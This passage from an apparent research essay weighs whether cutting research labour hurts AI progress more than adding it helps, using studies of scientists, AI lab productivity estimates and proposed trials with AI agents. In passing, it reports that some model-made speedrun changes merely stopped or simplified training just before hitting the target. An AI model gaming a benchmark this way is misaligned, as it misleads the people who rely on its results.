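Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They worked on its central topics but drew on more recent research from elsewhere, and a disproportionate number of their papers became highly cited. They mainly entered subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Very few of the 452 stars had held formal power over rivals. Three had recently sat on a committee that judged grant applications, and another three had edited journals. The researchers suggest that an eminent scientist's presence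 alone deters outsiders.

Research labour in these subfields didn't necessarily fall, because other scientists moved in, so the result is weak evidence that even the best researchers are dispensable. The count also leaves out the star's own papers and whatever the newcomers would have published in the subfields they came from. A company whose staff all became slower at once would have no outside researchers to make up the loss. The closer parallel is a laboratory that loses one senior researcher and lets colleagues with different ideas take over the chips. The study suggests that such a loss may do little harm, or even help, if the senior researcher had discouraged other approaches.

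### An influx of mathematicians

The best-known case of a sudden rise in research labour is the arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the West. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used records of publications, citations and employers to study how the newcomers affected mathematicians already in the United States. More than 1,000 mathematicians left the former Soviet Union, and about 30 per cent of them settled in the United States, according to a summary with the same title from NBER (2012), the American economics institute that circulated the paper.

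American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with the Soviets' became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally important paper. The total output of mathematicians already in the US fell, and the Soviet newcomers' work made up for the loss. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that overall output grew greatly.

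The small gain is surprising because mathematicians need hardly any equipment and have no experiments to wait for, so extra people might be expected to help mathematics more than most sciences. For the same reason, a shortage of something like chips can't explain it. The returns to more mathematicians may really have been low. Or the number of working mathematicians may have risen much less than the number of arrivals, because universities had a limited number of posts and newcomers took some that Americans would otherwise have held. A count of papers could also miss part of a real gain, because journals have limited space.

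If the second explanation is right, the study measures the effect of replacing some researchers with others rather than the effect of adding more. AI workers don't need university posts, but they need chips and someone to approve their experiments. A fixed supply of anything research requires can limit the gain from extra labour, even in a field without expensive equipment.

In these studies, outsiders entered the field after a star died, and established mathematicians withdrew after newcomers arrived. Total labour therefore changed by less than the initial loss or arrival, so dividing the change in output by the size of that loss or arrival would understate labour's effect on output.

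### Why these cases don't reveal an asymmetry

The table sets out what each study measured.

| Event | Change in labour | Result | Whose output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissals in Nazi Germany | Loss of 10% of human capital | 0.2 standard deviations lower, lasting | Scientists in Germany |
| 112 sudden deaths | One eminent coauthor lost | 5 to 8% lower, lasting | Surviving coauthors |
| 452 deaths | One star lost per subfield | About 5% higher, imprecise | Everyone in the subfield except the star |
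| Soviet emigration | About 300 arrivals in the United States | No large increase | Mathematicians in the United States |

None of these studies measures both a loss and a gain on a comparable scale. Contrasting a German loss with an American gain would mix any asymmetry with differences between countries, subjects and decades.

Greenblatt and Lifland argue that evidence from comparable fields would apply equally to the slow aliens in the thought experiment, and that it does not account for how much computing power AI laboratories actually have. This objection would apply even to a perfect study of another science. Suppose a study of chemistry found that halving the staff halves output, while doubling the staff adds only 10 per cent. A forecaster might conclude that AI laboratories would also gain little from extra labour. The aliens could draw the same conclusion about their own laboratories,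 but they would be badly wrong if human researchers are as far ahead of them as the thought experiment supposes.

Evidence from chemistry can't show where AI research stands relative to its own limits, but this objection is weaker against a survey of many sciences. If the curve bent near current staffing levels in 18 fields out of 20, some general cause would probably be keeping staffing near the bend, and sensible spending is an obvious candidate. AI laboratories also try to spend sensibly, so we should then expect a bend near their current headcount too. But sensible spending can balance only what a laboratory is able to buy, so even a consistent pattern across 20 sciences would be little evidence about the gain from faster or much better researchers.

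### How much labour AI laboratories have gained

Studying AI laboratories avoids the problem of comparing different sciences. Their research labour has been rising quickly, but it is hard to measure by how much. Cunningham and colleagues compile several indicators, which differ widely. At Anthropic, the amount of code each engineer added to the company's software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The company's staff estimated their own productivity gain at about fourfold. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated gains of 1.4- to twofold.

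The measured gains shrink as the indicators get closer to useful work. An engineer can add eight times as many lines of code without finishing eight times as many projects, because AI systems may write longer code than a person would, or code that is soon replaced. Finishing more projects may also do little for research if the bottleneck is elsewhere. People can also misjudge their own speed, and a study of early 2025 found that AI tools made software developers less productive.

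The quality of AI labour has risen as well. Anthropic compared Claude's choices at decision points in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better choice about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This shows that judgement improved, but not how much better the choices were. Winning 64 per cent of comparisons by a small margin would hardly change the pace of research, and could matter much less than winning a few by a large margin.

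The improvement is also uneven. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally outperform people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. They expect AI to contribute most where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run faster, and least where they are hard to check, as in designing a new architecture. A laboratory could therefore have far more labour than before for some tasks and hardly any more for others. If it needs both kinds, its total research labour has risen by much less than the eightfold increase in code.

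### Where the 9 and 15 per cent come from

Using one of these indicators, Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI systems already improve research enough to make progress accelerate by itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

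Research effort here combines people, AI workers and experiment compute. The third number comes from comparing models' scores with their training compute. Scores are about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of training compute, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 on the scale used. The calculation assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

They estimate the return to research by comparing two growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and they assume that research effort has too, since both staff and chips have grown at about that rate. The ratio of the two rates is therefore 1, which means that a laboratory has had to double its research effort with every doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady, because ideas get harder to find.

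AI systems could take over this job if each doubling of efficiency made them good enough to double research effort without more people or chips. A doubling adds only about 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). If each point raises it by less, every doubling takes longer than the one before.

The 9 per cent comes from Anthropic's recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. The calculation assumes that AI added nothing to engineers' productivity at the start of this period and had quadrupled it by the end, which is a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. At that rate, the 4.5 points from one doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about half.

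We can repeat the calculation with the other indicators. In the table, we assume that each increase happened over the same 16 points and raised all research effort, not just engineers' output.

| Increase in productivity | Gain per point |
|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 2% |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 4% |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's staff) | 9% |
| 8-fold (code added per engineer at Anthropic) | 14% |
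| 9.4-fold (needed for self-sustaining acceleration) | 15% |

Even the increase in code falls just short of the threshold.

### How uncertain the comparison is

Several corrections would lower the 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the fourfold figure itself, and they point out that research as a whole speeds up by less than the people doing it. If labour and computing power have equal weights, making everyone four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the gain falls to 4 per cent per point. If labour has a weight of one-third, the gain falls to 3 per cent per point. The calculation also combines a survey from Claude Mythos Preview's system card with another model's score.

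A separate method also suggests a lower figure. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the effect of one more point equals the improvement in each AI worker multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running them. Older estimates imply that a point makes an AI worker 15 to 30 per cent more useful. We calculate that AI workers would then have to account for 29 to 58 per cent of research spending to produce a gain of 9 per cent per point, and at least half of spending to reach the threshold. The true share is unknown and may be rising fast, but it seems unlikely to have averaged close to a third since February 2025. However, the usefulness estimates date from 2023 and combine two studies of different models and tasks, so they could be far too low for today's AI workers.

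The gap may be smaller than it looks, because an average over 16 points hides any change along the way. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been rising, and note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold.

The threshold also depends on how fast efficiency has grown. The table uses several of the growth estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with the other values held fixed.

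| Yearly growth in efficiency | Threshold per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (main stage of training, large models) | 18% |
| 3-fold (their choice) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages, a higher estimate) | 7% |

In the last row, 9 per cent per point would be enough to sustain an acceleration, but only if one also accepts the fourfold figure and treats it as a gain for research as a whole. With equal weights for labour and computing power, the gain is 4 per cent, which is below every threshold in the table.

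The threshold is probably higher for a laboratory with fixed computing power. The assumption that efficiency raises capability as much as training compute does comes from a period when both were growing. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements suggest that some new methods help only in larger training runs. If so, better algorithms will raise capability less when training runs stay the same size. Halving the effect of efficiency on capability would double the threshold to about 31 per cent.

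We can therefore be fairly confident that AI did not, on average, sustain an acceleration by itself between early 2025 and mid-2026. We are much less certain whether each further point now adds enough, because nearly all the evidence is about the average.

### Little extra labour or little use for it

Suppose a laboratory's algorithmic progress became 30 per cent faster after it adopted AI agents. If the agents had multiplied its research labour by eight, the elasticity of progress to labour would be only 0.13. Extra labour would then add very little, which would be strong evidence that returns have begun to fall off. If the agents had multiplied labour by 1.7, the elasticity would be 0.5, which is what equal weights imply, and there would be no reason to think returns have begun to fall off. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how much labour the agents added, and the indicators from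 Anthropic alone differ by a factor of two.

A disappointing result could also reflect limits in what the AI agents can do. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents working alone on an algorithm often make quick progress and then run into diminishing returns. The agents may have found all the improvements they are able to find, even though a person with better judgement could find more. If so, a laboratory would gain little from more agents but a great deal from better ones.

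Growth in computing power makes the laboratories' record harder to interpret. If chips and labour have equal weights in research effort, a 3.3-fold yearly increase in chips would raise a laboratory's research effort 1.8-fold even with no added labour. Anyone who compared research effort before and after AI agents arrived would credit the agents with some of this increase. Laboratories have also bought more and better training data, which accounts for part of what looks like algorithmic progress.

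A steady trend in progress doesn't show that AI agents contributed nothing, because research is getting harder. If research effort has to triple every year to keep progress steady, progress might have slowed without the agents.

The trend in capability does look steady. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and efficiency triples each year. By our arithmetic, the two together should add about 16 to 18 points a year to the Epoch Capabilities Index without any acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is about one year of progress at that rate, and Anthropic took more than a year to achieve it.

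If Anthropic's research labour had been four times larger throughout, the index should have risen by about 24 points a year with equal weights. It rose much less, which is evidence against a fourfold gain for the whole period. This is weaker evidence against a gain that built up gradually, because new methods take months to reach a released model. The comparison also covers only two models from one company. The index measures general capability, so it wouldn't show the benefit if agents mostly made models cheaper to run.

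Even a reliable capability trend would so far provide very little evidence about asymmetry. Efficiency accounts for about 7 of the expected 17 points a year, and computing power for the rest. Doubling research labour would add about 3.0 points a year if returns were symmetric, and about 2.7 if ρ = −0.4, the value that limits research to 5.7 times today's pace. The difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either growth rate.

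The two possibilities become easier to distinguish as labour grows, but all the productivity estimates from 2026 are below tenfold, and the laboratories that supplied them have also kept adding chips. These laboratories have recorded no comparable loss of labour, so their data can't be used to measure the effect of one.

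## Experiments that could measure both directions

AI laboratories have no large loss of labour to study, but they could run experiments that give some projects fewer people or AI agents than usual and others more. Greenblatt and Lifland accept in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that such experiments could settle the matter. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, think forecasters have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing data. One reader replied that existing machine-learning research probably covers the useful data, but that seems wrong for asymmetry, because a paper usually reports what a team achieved, not what it would have achieved with a tenth of the labour.

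### What the test would need

If a trial gives some teams ten times the usual labour and they work 2.45 times as fast, the result fits both a CES formula with ρ = −0.4 and equal weights, and a constant elasticity of 0.39. With a tenth of the usual labour, the CES formula predicts 24 per cent of the usual pace, while the constant elasticity predicts 41 per cent. To tell them apart, the trial has to cut labour as well as add it, by the same factor and from the same starting point.

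Experiments must also hold computing power constant, and comparisons based on time limits or budgets often don't. According to METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), AI agents did better than people at low budgets and worse at high ones on RE-Bench and PaperBench, two sets of AI research tasks. If the chips run for as long as somebody is working, a longer time limit adds computing power as well as labour, and it's impossible to tell from the results which of them helped.

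The measure of output matters too, because a score can level off while progress continues. If a test has a maximum of 100 and the usual team scores 80, no amount of labour can raise the score by more than a quarter, while a loss of labour could bring it close to zero. METR (2026), in a note on measuring model ability, represents each person or agent by a curve of score against spending, which also shows the spending needed to reach a given score. A trial of asymmetry could similarly measure the time each team takes to reach a common level of efficiency.

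Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, show that the choice of measure can matter a lot. They tested how well 20 AI models design experiments, giving each attempt the same computing power. Their first measure is how much less computing power a model needs than a human expert to reach the same score. On this measure, the best models have doubled their performance every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their second measure is the quality of the final result, regardless of computing power, which has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Both measures come from the same runs, but only the first suggests that progress sped up as models approached the level of human experts.

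Finally, the teams need time to adapt, since a sudden change leaves them with methods that suit a team of a different size. Organisers could let every team work at its new size for a few months before measurement starts. Jaffe and Sherburn paid their human experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before each attempt. That makes it easier to get started, but it doesn't prepare anybody to work with ten times as many colleagues.

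### How large the changes would have to be

We would learn very little about asymmetry from halving or doubling labour. The table gives the pace of research as a multiple of the usual pace, with equal weights and fixed computing power.

| Change in labour | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 | Loss divided by gain if ρ = −0.4 | Teams needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled or halved | 1.41 or 0.71 | 1.38 or 0.69 | 1.05 | About 5,100 |
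| Ten times or a tenth | 3.16 or 0.32 | 2.45 or 0.24 | 1.67 | About 45 |
| 100 times or a hundredth | 10 or 0.10 | 3.9 or 0.04 | 6.5 | Fewer than 10 |

If ρ is −0.4, halving labour slows research by a factor only 5 per cent larger than the factor by which doubling labour speeds it up. A trial would have to detect that difference among teams that vary in talent and luck.

The last column gives our estimate of the number of teams needed. It assumes three groups of teams, one with less labour than usual, one with the usual amount and one with more, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the asymmetry at the standard 5 per cent significance level. It also assumes that a team one standard deviation above the average works about 1.65 times as fast as an average team with the same resources. If teams differed half as much on a logarithmic scale, a quarter as many would be enough. If ρ were −0.2,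 a tenfold change would need about 170 teams in each group instead of 45.

Small changes in labour can still measure the slope at today's level. With 45 teams in each group, a trial that halved and doubled labour would estimate the elasticity with a standard error of about 0.08. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the elasticity to labour is a third, their estimates of the returns to AI research fall by a factor of three, all to below the level at which progress would keep accelerating. A modest trial could therefore change a forecast substantially, even if it provided no evidence about asymmetry.

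### Teams of people

A trial could randomly assign people to teams of different sizes, or give them different numbers of hours, and set them all the same research problem. The NanoGPT speedrun is a promising source of problems because progress on it is easy to measure and has been fairly regular. METR (2026) counted 77 records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. In later work on the speedrun, METR estimated that the labour needed for each further 1 per cent improvement stayed at about 16 hours as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

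This steady cost suggests that ideas have not become much harder to find over that range, though METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider one. It isn't enough to estimate the elasticity to labour, because nobody knows how fast the records would have fallen over the same months with ten times as many contributors or a tenth as many.

People can't work ten times as many hours in a week, so organisers could imitate the three imaginary companies by giving individuals 4, 40 or 400 hours with the same total computing power. At the $150 an hour that METR assumes, 45 people in each group would cost about $3 million. The people with four hours would need to already know the problem and the code well, or the trial would mostly measure how long it takes to get started.

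A cheap trial of this kind might study the wrong part of the curve relating labour to progress. Two leading speedrun contributors told METR they had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing power across all their records, roughly what the labour behind one record would cost at the wage METR used. One said the bottleneck was ideas, not computing power. Extra labour could help a great deal on such a problem even if it would add little at a laboratory that spends more on chips than on staff.

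Matching a laboratory's ratio of chips to people would be expensive. NormalCorp has 2,500 H100s per researcher, so one researcher's share for a week is 420,000 chip-hours. At a typical rental price of $3.49 an hour, that costs about $1.5 million, or $200 million for 135 people.

If large experiments are the scarce input, organisers could imitate the shortage more cheaply by allowing each team only a few full-length runs and letting it use smaller tests for everything else. A record speedrun takes less than a fifth of an H100-hour, so 40 H100-hours would be enough for about 210 full-length runs, and no laboratory can run anywhere near that many full-sized experiments per researcher each week. Comparing a contest that limited full-length runs with one that rationed chip-hours would also help to show which shortage matters.

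In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomised trials to measure how readily labour and computing power replace each other, and also hoped to estimate the parallelisation penalty. Their paper with Cunningham and colleagues a year later lists such a trial among the data still needed and reports no results from one. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets, which would be easier to organise than changing the size of their teams.

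### AI agents on the same task

AI agents are easier to experiment on than people. Organisers can change how many agents work on a problem, how fast they work and which model runs them, and can start every attempt with the same knowledge. Agents also cost little compared with the experiments they run. In a research campaign by the agents of *Athanor* (2026), a system for improving models after their main stage of training, 3,086 GPU-hours cost about $10,800, and the agents accounted for only 9 per cent of the $11,800 total. If the cost of agents rises in proportion to their labour, running such a campaign three times, with a tenth of the usual labour, the usual amount and ten times as much, would cost about $44,000. Running each version 45 times would cost about $2 million.

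#### Speed

The same campaign shows why slowing researchers down might matter more than speeding them up. The agents were working for only about 9 per cent of their 416 hours, and the GPUs spent less than 1 per cent of their hours idle waiting for an agent. If the agents spent the other 91 per cent of their time waiting for results, agents ten times as fast would finish the campaign 1.09 times as fast, while agents ten times as slow would take 1.8 times as long. Only a trial would show how much more the faster agents could gain by using the waiting time to plan better experiments.

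Simulated hardware could make such a trial very cheap. *ComputeWise* (2026) describes a simulated GPU that replays recorded training runs to an agent, with their original timing and results. In one example, the agent's tokens cost about $2, while the GPU time would have cost about $520. Organisers could stretch or compress the recorded times to make the agents faster or slower relative to their chips. But such a simulator can return only recorded results, so the trial would measure how well agents organise known work and couldn't reward them for experiments nobody has tried.

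Agents may also fail to adapt when their circumstances change. The eight models in *ComputeWise* spent only 52 per cent of their GPU time on work needed for the answer. Neither asking them to finish faster or keep every GPU busy nor giving them a job scheduler fixed this. If agents keep their habits when they have ten times as many colleagues, a trial would understate what a well-organised laboratory could gain.

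#### Quality

TasteVal comes closest to the required design. In each attempt, the model under test proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, the same in every attempt, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use one H100 for up to 40 hours and last up to 120 hours overall. Within the time limit, there is no token limit on the model's thinking. The tasks include choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline.

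The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the experts with 2.3 times less computing power (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt. The models range from far worse than the experts to better, so the study varies researcher quality in both directions while holding experiment compute fixed.

However, it doesn't measure asymmetry, because it defines quality by its effect. A model that needs half the computing power counts as twice as good, and one that needs double counts as half as good. To find out whether the loss from a drop in quality is larger than the gain from an equal rise, we would need to measure quality separately, for example with tests that involve no research, and then see how the computing power needed changes with it.

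The scoring also makes large differences hard to compare. Any model that ends below the expert's first submission gets the same multiplier, and a model gets no extra credit for exceeding the expert's best score. Jaffe and Sherburn deal with this by comparing older models with GPT-4 and newer ones with a stronger reference model, then converting the results to a common scale. A large loss and a large gain would therefore come from different comparisons.

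Forecasts are very sensitive to measurements like these. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model without further adjustment, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent. They chose tasks that are easy to check and give quick feedback, which they note may make AI research taste look more advanced than it is.

#### Number

None of these studies varied the number of agents while keeping the number of chips fixed. METR gave individual agents up to $10,000 and five days to improve a speedrun record, with constant access to 32 GPUs. For the newer models, each doubling of spending added roughly the same speed-up. But experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, so a larger budget mainly went on more computing time. By the end, Claude Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5 per cent faster and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. The Decoder's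 *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the tests left out several newer models, which may do better.

The runs also show why adding copies could give a misleading result. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, mostly different combinations of a few settings. Ten copies might try many of the same combinations. Their progress would then level off because they lacked ideas, but an observer could easily blame a shortage of chips. Running the trial with a mix of models and some human researchers would help separate the two explanations.

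*PrimeScientist* (2026) gives partial evidence that better planning can replace some trial and error. It tested a system that spends more of its effort on planning against another method, giving each a million tokens per task for planning and execution. The system made 112 attempts across six tasks, compared with 158 for the other method, and did about as well or better. This doesn't directly measure the effect of more labour, because both methods had the same number of tokens.

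*RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI systems that do AI research, lets organisers set an agent's budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them. They could keep that budget fixed and vary the agents. None of these studies of people or agents has yet reported the effects of both multiplying and dividing labour by the same factor while keeping computing power fixed.

#### Whether the results would carry over

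Small trials might overstate what labour achieves, because a method can improve a trial's result without being useful elsewhere. The speedrun's maintainer judged that only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth adopting. Some of the other changes stopped or simplified training just before the model reached the exact target.

Small trials could also understate the gain if new algorithms tend to save more computing power in larger models, as *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports. Organisers could check by testing each group's best methods on models ten and a hundred times larger. If the methods from the group with the most labour lost more of their advantage than the others, the original trial would have overstated the gain. But Ho and Whitfill note that testing a method at frontier scale needs enough computing power for a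 frontier training run, which few organisations have.

### A laboratory's own projects

A large AI company could avoid most doubts about realism by randomising labour across its real projects. It already has the chips, the staff and a record of which ideas ended up in its main training runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this kind of trial but warn that it would be expensive.

Running the experiment at the necessary size would also be impossible with human staff. If the usual project has ten people, giving 45 projects ten times as many would take 4,500 people, which is more than NormalCorp's entire workforce, and the other two groups would need staff too. Doubling and halving team sizes would be feasible but would require thousands of projects to reveal an asymmetry.

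AI labour makes it practical to test a tenfold change in labour. According to Fortune's figures for OpenAI, the 90th-percentile researcher already spends more than ten times as much on agents as the median researcher. The company could randomly assign researchers a daily agent budget of $60, $600 or $6,000 while keeping each person's allowance for experiments the same. With 45 researchers in each group, this would cost about $300,000 a day, or $18 million over 60 working days, which is small compared with the company's spending on computing power.

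The analysis would also have to count human labour. If agents currently supply half of a researcher's total labour, cutting the agent budget to a tenth leaves 55 per cent of the total, while raising it tenfold multiplies the total by 5.5. Because the cut is less than twofold and the increase more than fivefold, the trial would show a small loss and a large gain even if returns were symmetric. To make the changes equal, the company would have to know how much labour agents supply now, which is one of the most uncertain numbers in the debate.

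Results from separate projects might also differ from results for a whole company. In the trial, a project with plentiful labour has a fixed allowance of chips, whereas a company with more labour on every project could move chips to the best ideas. The trial would therefore understate the gain from more labour. Ideas also spread between colleagues, so a discovery by a well-staffed project might help one with little labour and make the loss look smaller than it is. Even 45 very large projects wouldn't reproduce the difficulty of coordinating 200,000 workers.

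### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and in many cases share. They chose these data to find out whether AI progress could accelerate by itself, so only some are relevant to asymmetry.

| Data they ask for | What it would add on asymmetry |
|---|---|
| A trial that randomises research labour and experiment compute, the same trial with AI labour, or a survey of managers | Direct evidence, if it includes large cuts as well as large increases |
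| Returns to spending on agents, people and mixed teams, on real training problems | Where the curve flattens, if experiment compute stays fixed |
| A randomised trial of how extra AI capability affects productivity | The gain from better AI workers, but not the loss from worse ones |
| Spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by area and over time | Whether the elasticity to labour falls as labour grows |
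| Staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers | How much human labour has changed |
| The share of technical advances that AI produced | How much labour AI has added |
| A fuller study of the trade-off between training compute and the compute that runs models | How to convert quality into number |
| Interviews with staff about where AI falls short | Whether weak AI or scarce chips limits the gain |
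| Efficiency gains at several model sizes | Whether small trials carry over to large models |
| Training compute since 2024, and total research spending with an index of prices | How fast progress and total effort have grown |
| Capability at many levels of training compute, compute used after the main stage of training, spending on data, company revenue and financing costs, and AI's effects on its users' output | Very little |

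The survey of managers is the cheapest of the direct tests. It would ask how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice both. Although no question mentions a cut, comparing the last two answers would give an estimate of its effect, because going from twice both inputs to twice the computing power alone halves the number of researchers. If the effect of a change in labour depends only on the ratio of researchers to chips, this is equivalent to halving the staff today.

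At ρ = −0.4, managers with perfect judgement would answer 1.38, 1.38 and 2. Doubling researchers would multiply progress by 1.38, and halving them would divide it by 1.45 (2 divided by 1.38). At ρ = 0, both figures would be 1.41. No manager could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two cases. The survey would be more useful if it asked managers about having ten times as many researchers and a tenth as many, and asked them to assume their teams had had a year to adjust. The answers would still be opinions about situations nobody has experienced.

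Spending data could reveal more without any trial. In a company that minimises its costs, labour's share of research spending shows the elasticity of research output with respect to labour. If the ratio of labour, including AI labour, to experiment compute rose tenfold, a labour share of 50 per cent would stay the same at ρ = 0 but fall to 28 per cent at ρ = −0.4. This difference is much larger than the one managers would have to detect. A company can also buy any amount of AI labour at a known price, which it can't do with outstanding human researchers, so its spending on agents should be a better guide to their value.

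This evidence would show only how the elasticity changes as labour grows from today's level. To estimate the elasticity with less labour, a company would also need past figures from when labour was scarcer relative to chips. Those figures would have to separate research from product work, and experiments from final training runs. No laboratory has published such a series.
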